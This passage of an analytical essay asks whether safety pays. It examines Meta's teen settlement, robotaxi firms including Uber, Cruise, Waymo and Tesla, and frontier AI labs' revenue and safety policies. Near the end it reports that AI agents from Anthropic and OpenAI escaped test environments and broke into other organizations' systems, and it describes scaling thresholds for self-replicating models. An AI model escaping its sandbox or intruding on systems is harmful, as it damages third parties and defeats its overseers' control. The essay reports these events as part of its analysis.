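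The smaller sums mattered more than their size in the table suggests, because they gave Meta a way to estimate what later cases might cost. If 1,000 other plaintiffs each won $6 million, the bill would be $6 billion. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, so its child safety award works out at roughly $450 a resident. At that rate, a nationwide award would be about $150 billion. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), Meta told the court in Oakland that the penalties there could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts dismissed. Compared with the last two figures, $12 billion over ten years looks cheap, at an average of about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue a year.

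The changes to the apps may cost Meta more than the settlement payment. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta also has to silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers, offer them a feed without algorithmic personalization, and pay for an independent auditor. Teenagers who spend less time on Instagram see fewer advertisements, so Meta probably would not have agreed to all these changes without the lawsuits.

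The changes may not go far enough. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that infinite scroll stays and that the auditor's recommendations don't bind Meta. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but still warns people against celebrating the verdicts. Its serious objection to the whole approach is that infinite scroll would hardly hold anyone's attention if the posts were dull, so a court that punishes the design may in practice be punishing the platform for what people say on it. The appeals may decide how far judges accept that argument.

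Meta also negotiated an unusual term about its rivals. It owes the extra $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules and agree to comparable payments. In that case, Meta's daily limit for teenagers also drops to one hour and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta explained the term in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) by saying that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". That describes the problem fairly, and it also gives Meta a reason to want its competitors under the same restrictions. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes the arrangement as a bounty that a company pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and could find no precedent for it.

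A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama, accepting limits much like Meta's and agreeing to pay $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. In late November, researchers were still warning that Meta's restrictions would work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat signed on (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*). A lawsuit can make safety profitable for the company being sued, but teenagers who reach the two-hour limit on Instagram can still switch to YouTube.

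## Did caution pay in driverless cars?

The race to build driverless taxis is the closest precedent for the race to build advanced AI. Companies spent billions of dollars before earning much, and each feared entering the market late. Their product was also an AI system whose behavior they couldn't fully predict. Unlike a flaw in a login system, a crash is easy to trace to one company.

### Uber

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

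The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognized 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the employee instead, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

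The board put the operator's distraction first among the causes, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees and no dedicated safety manager. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the videos, even though those few checks had caught 18 people breaking the rule against using phones in less than a year. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two employees. Uber then cut this to one, which it said let it put more test cars on the road. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

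Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. Uber resumed testing nine months later, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Toyota and other investors still valued the unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019. But it was losing about $500 million a year, and the pandemic then sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a start-up called Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash delayed Uber's work on driverless cars, but Uber might have given up anyway.

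### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, expanded quickly. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By autumn Cruise was running, testing or preparing services in more than a dozen cities.

On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

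Cruise's staff met regulators the next day but didn't tell them about the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which concluded that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show it, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

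Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in federal and state penalties over its incomplete reports. It lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, so the penalties equaled about seven hours of losses. Losing the permits cost it far more, because it still had to pay its engineers while Waymo carried the passengers. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the business, General Motors said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because of growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take.

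A human driver had caused the first impact, so if Cruise had described the dragging at once, it might have faced only a recall and a short pause.

### Waymo's record

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin one at a time over the next four years. Some people criticized this pace. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo looked a lot smarter in hindsight.

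Waymo later grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In 2026 the trade group NetChoice put the figure at more than 500,000.

Waymo publishes its crash record, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo had, whoever was at fault, with a rough estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

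| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties and cover only ordinary streets. Waymo weights them toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because a federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

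A company's figures about its own safety deserve suspicion, but Waymo's are easier to check than most because federal rules require it to report its crashes and it lets anyone download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurers' group that runs crash tests, published its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though over few miles.

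Critics also say that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo's help, partly answers this. It found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent car models. No public data allow a good comparison with professional drivers. A report from the group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has more severe crashes than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, but Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, rejects that claim. Waymo's three serious crashes are in any case too few for fine comparisons.

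No one can yet say whether Waymo prevents deaths, either. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, only about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven. Koopman thinks it will take a billion miles to know, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Waymo has also driven little in snow, and its cars stick to city roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

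### Trouble on the freeways

Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, and its caution looked weakest there in 2026. In May some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo recalled thousands of cars to fix the problem (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It kept expanding in October, adding nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

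In November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another appeared to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, calling its driverless cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the construction zone (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country. It then issued two recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

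An older fix is also in doubt. Waymo updated its software in 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The federal car safety regulator is now asking whether the update worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, so Waymo can have an excellent crash record and still be taking risks. A larger fleet will have more incidents even if each car drives as well as before. But Waymo was adding territory while its May problem was still unsolved. When Waymo was much smaller, Koopman worried that the need to satisfy its funders might push it to grow too fast.

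### Tesla

Waymo and Cruise had to pay people to supervise their test cars. Tesla instead sold driver-assistance software to ordinary customers and told them to supervise it. In 2025 it charged them $8,000, or $99 a month, for the version called Full Self-Driving.

The arrangement also leaves much of the responsibility with the driver. In 2019 a Tesla owner in Florida using the simpler Autopilot system bent down to find a dropped phone. His car ran through an intersection, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury put one-third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The total equals about a day of Tesla's revenue, and the company said it would appeal.

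Verdicts like that would matter a lot if they became routine. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. At $243 million each, four fatal crashes a month would cost Tesla nearly $12 billion a year, about three times its 2025 profit. But July was a record month, and a crash with the software running isn't necessarily the software's fault. Victims' families may not know it was running. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in partly redacted federal records.

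Tesla has been more careful with its own robotaxis, where it can't blame a customer for a crash. It began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. In July 2026 it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This proves little, because a driver with the average human injury-crash rate in Waymo's cities would have about a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

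By December Tesla was claiming 10 million robotaxi miles, though these may include miles with a supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Its new Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, crashed eight times in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The crashes were less serious than they sound, since four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in tests with a driver (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

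Tesla's results make it hard to conclude that caution simply won. From 2023 to 2025 its annual car deliveries fell by about 10%, while its share price rose by about 80%. Newer rivals and Elon Musk's politics probably explain the lost sales better than worries about Autopilot do. The shares rose largely because investors expected Tesla to dominate robotaxis and humanoid robots. The market valued Tesla at about $1.5 trillion at the end of 2025, and investors valued Waymo at $126 billion about a month later. The two valuations aren't directly comparable, because Tesla also sells cars and batteries. Still, investors plainly didn't think that selling unfinished software to the public had ruined Tesla's chances.

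### Why is Waymo ahead?

Caution probably helped Waymo, mainly by keeping it on the road while its competitors were suspended. But caution wasn't enough to keep Argo AI open. Ford and Volkswagen closed the joint venture in 2022 because of its cost, although it had no scandal like Cruise's.

Better technology is a second explanation. Waymo started early, and its cars carry radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, while Tesla's rely on cameras. The New Republic cites an estimate of $20,000 per car for the hardware on Waymo's newest model, or about $90 million for a fleet of 4,488. The extra sensors look like a costly safety practice that Waymo has kept despite competition, since no law requires them and Tesla, a large rival, does without them. But Waymo's cars may need them to drive at all, which would make them a basic part of the product.

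Waymo also had an owner that could afford to wait for a profit. The group of Alphabet businesses that includes Waymo lost $4.4 billion in 2024, when Alphabet made a profit of $100 billion. Cruise's loss in 2023 equaled more than a quarter of General Motors' profit. Waymo doesn't publish its accounts, but if an average ride costs $20, which is a guess, 500,000 rides a week bring in about $520 million a year. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Caution has helped Waymo win customers, but nobody has shown that it has made Waymo a profit.

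The fourth explanation is that regulators removed Waymo's main rival. California suspended Cruise 11 weeks after letting both companies charge fares across San Francisco, and for about two years Waymo had the city's only driverless taxis. Passengers might not have stopped using Cruise on their own, because the woman under the Cruise car wasn't a customer and riders had no good way to compare the two companies' safety. The permit system made her injury disastrous for Cruise's business, and Waymo has now lost its freeway trips under the same system.

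Only one company leads in driverless cars, so nobody can measure how much each cause contributed. From the order of events, it seems to me that Alphabet's money made caution affordable and the permits gave that caution most of its commercial value, though this reading would be easy to overstate.

### How far the case applies to AI

The claim that safety pays suits driverless cars unusually well, because crashes are common enough to count. Over 10 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo about seven, so the difference soon becomes clear. By contrast, imagine that one AI lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless rival has a 2% chance. After ten years, the careful lab would have a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one 82%, so customers couldn't tell them apart by their records.

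Crashes are also visible, since they leave wreckage, witnesses and video. But Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so researchers can't calculate its competitors' crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

The harm from each crash is limited too. Arizona and California each acted after one person had died or been badly hurt, when few driverless cars were on the road. Learning from early accidents could also work for an AI agent that deletes a client's files, but it would be little use against an AI system whose first serious accident killed thousands of people.

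## Do frontier AI labs earn more by being safer?

Anthropic has argued harder than any other frontier lab that safety pays. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI cared too little about safety. It sells the Claude family of AI models, mostly to businesses. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic is known for caution, but most of the evidence suggests that something else drove this growth.

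### What Anthropic tells customers and investors

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She compared a lab that reports its models' failures to a carmaker that publishes crash tests. In spring 2026 she told an audience at Stanford that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026).

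Amodei sounds less confident in the full transcript, which McDowell (2026) introduces. She said that safety and revenue were completely aligned "until pretty recently". Now, she said, models improve so quickly that "the tension is about time", because customers want a new model at once and the lab needs longer to understand its dangers. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, had been blunter that February. He said that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made this "even harder" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

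The comparison with crash tests also has limits. Independent testers produced the crash ratings, while AI labs choose and publish most of the tests of their own models. Crash ratings also measured the danger to the buyer, but an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the lab. Crash ratings did little for pedestrians, who hadn't bought the car either.

Unlike carmakers, airlines learned not to advertise safety. During the 1980s Pan Am advertised its security while hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights. An aviation security expert told Fortune (2026) that the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people. Talking about safety reminded passengers that planes crash. Anthropic takes a similar risk when Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between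 10% and 25%.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic suggests in it that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, but also warns that delaying or limiting its models could slow its gains relative to rivals. It doesn't estimate which effect is larger. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so these filings list almost everything that could go wrong, and the warning alone doesn't show that delays are expensive.

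Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about the AI industry, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. Anthropic's executives would have had little reason to play this down to investors if they were sure that extra safety raised profits.

The same document explains why Anthropic's conduct is imperfect evidence on this question. The company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' profits against the public benefit, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They can keep a safety practice that loses money for as long as the company can afford it.

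### What would a delay cost?

Anthropic disclosed that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. That revenue was $16.956 billion, so the newer models' share was at least about $13.6 billion, or $4.5 billion a month.

That is much more than a month's delay would have cost. When a better Claude comes out, existing customers move their spending to it. If all the new models had arrived a month late, many customers would have kept paying for the old ones. The loss would have ranged from nothing, if everyone stayed, to $4.5 billion, if everyone left. If a tenth of the spending had gone to rivals, the loss would have been about $450 million.

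The 80% figure does show how fast the product ages. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, at six to 12 months. If a new model's advantage fades at that rate from the day it is ready, a three-month delay loses 16% to 29% of the benefit of being ahead, and a six-month delay 29% to 50%. A lab that is already behind has no lead to lose, but it may lose more customers during the delay.

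Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models that compared less well with OpenAI's and to customers' concerns about data retention. If that is right, a few months of weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reverse it.

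How much a delay costs also depends on how easily customers can leave, and analysts disagree about this. PitchBook thinks companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, so deeply into their procedures for testing and releasing software that a better model won't displace it. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a research firm, describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after each new release. Both are probably right about different customers, since switching is fairly easy for a company that only sends questions to a model, but not for one whose engineers have spent a year building their work around Claude Code.

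If customers found it hard to switch to a competitor, Anthropic would lose less business by delaying a model for safety's sake, but it would also lose less by neglecting safety, as was the case at Microsoft.

### Why businesses say they choose a model

The most quoted surveys come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. They asked companies why they had switched from one AI model to another:

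| Reason for switching | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 46% | 22% |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Performance | 42% | 61% |

Security came first by a small margin in 2024, at 46% (quoted in Willison, 2024), and well behind a year later, at 22% (heise, *Changing of the guard*). But the surveys described it differently, as "security and safety" in 2024 and "security and compliance" in 2025. The 2025 survey also covered only 150 technical leaders, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). The fall may therefore be weak evidence of how buyers' priorities changed.

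Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and would benefit from a finding that safety sells, so its 2025 result is more believable than one that favored the company. Investors' surveys deserve more suspicion when they rank the labs. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first, with 32% of business use to OpenAI's 25%. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and put OpenAI first. According to The Decoder, 78% of companies in that survey used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. The two firms also measured different things. Menlo estimated how much work companies gave each model, while a16z counted the companies using each one and left out AI coding start-ups, which use Claude heavily.

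The largest survey, which had no AI lab's investor behind it, was run by The Harris Poll for Dataiku. Of the 600 chief information officers surveyed, the executives in charge of a company's technology, 55% had already changed their AI supplier at least once, mainly to cut costs. Dataiku sells software for using several companies' models side by side, so it has a reason to report that switching is common, but it gains nothing by making safety look unimportant.

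Price seems to be growing more important. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a technology executive who called the danger of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between its second and third quarters. Lower prices leave less money for precautions that customers don't ask for.

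### Which kind of safety do customers buy?

Businesses do want some kinds of safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, makes the best case that they do. Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks supported this view. Many buyers also believed that Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech.

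In all these cases, a failure would hurt the buyer, who has some chance of noticing it. A bank that asks Claude to summarize loan applications will eventually find out if Claude invents incomes. If customers trick the bank's chatbot into revealing someone else's balance, the bank is held responsible. Reliability and data protection therefore meet most of the conditions under which a market rewards safety. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas and formerly its head of sales and partnerships, described the appeal in terms of whether the model does what the customer asked, which is close to what people want from any software.

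The same bank can't tell whether Claude would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Anthropic removes some papers about dangerous viruses from Claude's training data and uses separate AI models to check conversations for attempts to get round its rules. A customer may notice these measures only when they go wrong, for example if one blocks a drug company's harmless question about a virus. So customers experience protection against catastrophe mainly as refusals, delays and higher prices.

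The two kinds of safety overlap, and customers pay for work that serves both. Dario Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses wanted. A model that reliably follows instructions is better at reading contracts, and may also be less likely to pursue its own aims. Training it to ignore hidden commands in a web page protects the customer's files as well as the public.

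But some safety measures cost a lab revenue directly. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not all of these customers were dangerous, since a customer can break commercial terms without threatening anyone. Still, Anthropic has a milder version of Meta's problem with scam advertisers, because it earns money from some customers it ought to turn away.

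### Was it the coding?

The rival explanation for Anthropic's success is that Claude was better at writing software, and the timing supports it. Anthropic has stressed safety since 2021, but its revenue jumped from $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The release of Claude Code in February 2025 could more easily explain that sudden rise than a reputation for caution that had existed for years.

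Most analysts give this explanation. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credits Claude Code with Anthropic's commercial lead. PitchBook estimated that Claude had 54% of the business market for AI coding. Even a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, found that coding accounted for a large part of Anthropic's gains, and that Claude's writing and analysis also impressed technology chiefs.

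Individual customers told Kahn much the same. The design company Figma picked Claude for a tool that builds working apps because it wrote better code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some features of its office software to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Amazon also helped by investing in Anthropic and selling Claude to its cloud customers.

Companies' behavior in 2024 also fits the coding explanation better than their stated reasons do. In Menlo's survey that year, the reason companies gave most often for switching models was security and safety. But Anthropic's share of business use rose from 12% to 24% in 2024, as some companies moved to a new Claude model that had just become the best available. Shoppers who say they care about privacy show a similar gap between what they say and what they do.

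Anthropic charges more than many competitors, and in the reputation model, customers pay more to a company they trust. But Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, offers a simpler reason for the high prices. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the most expensive models per token, but it finished a typical business task for about $2.56, and Rolfes judged it the best value for money. Customers may therefore have been paying for efficiency rather than trust.

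Caution could have helped Anthropic with recruitment, which customers don't see. Its founders left OpenAI together because they shared a view about safety, and the same view may have attracted some of the researchers who later made Claude good at coding. This is plausible but hard to test with so few labs to compare. The broader research on corporate responsibility found little sign that workers reward responsible employers, but that finding may not apply to AI labs, because few other employers ask staff to help prevent a global catastrophe.

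I think that coding explains most of the growth, and that a good security record helped win banks, hospitals and other customers that couldn't have used Claude without one. Neither shows that a lab would earn more by spending another $1 billion on preventing a catastrophe.

### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

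Some of the public rewarded Anthropic at once, and Claude went to the top of Apple's US chart of free iPhone apps. Two of the usual obstacles were missing, because people could understand the dispute from a headline and switch chatbots in a few minutes. Some of the people who downloaded Claude may have been expressing a view of President Trump more than of AI safety.

The contract that Anthropic stood to lose was worth up to $200 million, or roughly one day of its revenue in the third quarter. About 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in that much in a year. Nobody outside the company knows how many people who downloaded the app became paying subscribers.

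The indirect costs could be far larger. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. That month Anthropic also sent senior staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

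A regulator can make safety profitable by charging every company for the harm it causes, but here the government penalized a company for refusing to drop a restriction. One can reasonably argue that elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful uses of a weapon or a database are acceptable, but that question matters less to the economics than the penalty does.

Anthropic kept the restriction anyway, and its revenue grew by 144% in the following quarter. The restriction nearly passes the test for a practice that pays, since it was costly and no law required it. But Anthropic could afford to lose the contract because its coding tools were making it grow so fast. A small lab with the Pentagon as its main customer would have faced a much harder choice.

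### Holding back Mythos

That spring Anthropic delayed the general release of Mythos, then its most capable model, because it was so good at finding security flaws that criminals or hostile governments could have used it to attack computers. Anthropic first gave access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about.

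Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that customers had asked for the model and that refusing them was "uncomfortable". The refusal is a good example of a costly precaution because it mainly protected people whose software had flaws, whether or not they paid Anthropic.

But the delay probably cost Anthropic less than it seemed to. It brought the company enormous publicity, and The Next Web credits Mythos, along with coding, for Anthropic's growth in the second quarter. By warning that a model is too dangerous to release, a lab also tells customers that the model is very capable. Anthropic was also short of computing power. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computers rented at short notice for well above the usual price. A company in that position gives up less by limiting an expensive new model to a few customers.

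Anthropic later sold much of what it had held back. According to Sacra, by autumn it offered the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Mythos 5.1, which had different safeguards and was available only through trusted programs for cybersecurity and life sciences. This lets a lab earn money while limiting access to the most dangerous abilities. It works less well once a competitor sells the same abilities to anyone, because a delay of a few weeks would then lead to a lasting loss of customers.

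### When the victims aren't customers

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. The harm was easy to see and to trace to one company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, regulators in Europe opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

There is little sign that xAI lost much business. It announced a $20 billion investment early that month, while the scandal was growing, and a week later the Pentagon said it would bring Grok onto its networks. SpaceX bought xAI in February, and its later AI revenue figures don't show how Grok's sales changed. Some companies may have quietly ruled Grok out. But most of the people in the pictures had no subscription to cancel, and some of the paying users were making the pictures.

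Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, a risk that had seemed hypothetical not long before. Customers have shown little reaction so far. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, so growth more than offset any business it lost over the break-ins. The strongest pressure has come from the European Commission. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

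This may be partly because the ability to break into a computer is closely related to the ability to find and fix its flaws, which businesses are eager to buy. A company choosing a coding agent could read these disclosures as a warning or as proof that the agent is good at its job.

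## What happened to the labs' safety promises when rivals pressed ahead?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful AI models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that a pause would do little good if competitors kept going. Each version of its safety policy is public, so readers can see which parts Anthropic kept despite competition.

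### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could give a little information about biological weapons but were too unreliable to be much help. A Level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

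Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to make it hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing one, it had to have experts try and fail to misuse it. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold, and design the tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

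Anthropic wrote in a footnote that competitors' dangerous models would not justify making its own dangerous, because that excuse would lead to a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to proposals from the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

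The promise weakened before 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger lines without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would have to admit the danger and press the US government to regulate. From then on the promise depended on what rivals did, though few people seem to have noticed.

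Anthropic also made smaller changes to its policy. In the policy's public log, Anthropic (2026) lists a few requirements that it missed in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and then extended the permitted interval from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated Level 3 safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Each change was defensible, and several made the policy easier to comply with. But the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

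### Why Anthropic withdrew it

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of the danger lines. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a line would persuade governments and other companies to act. Ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade anyone, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

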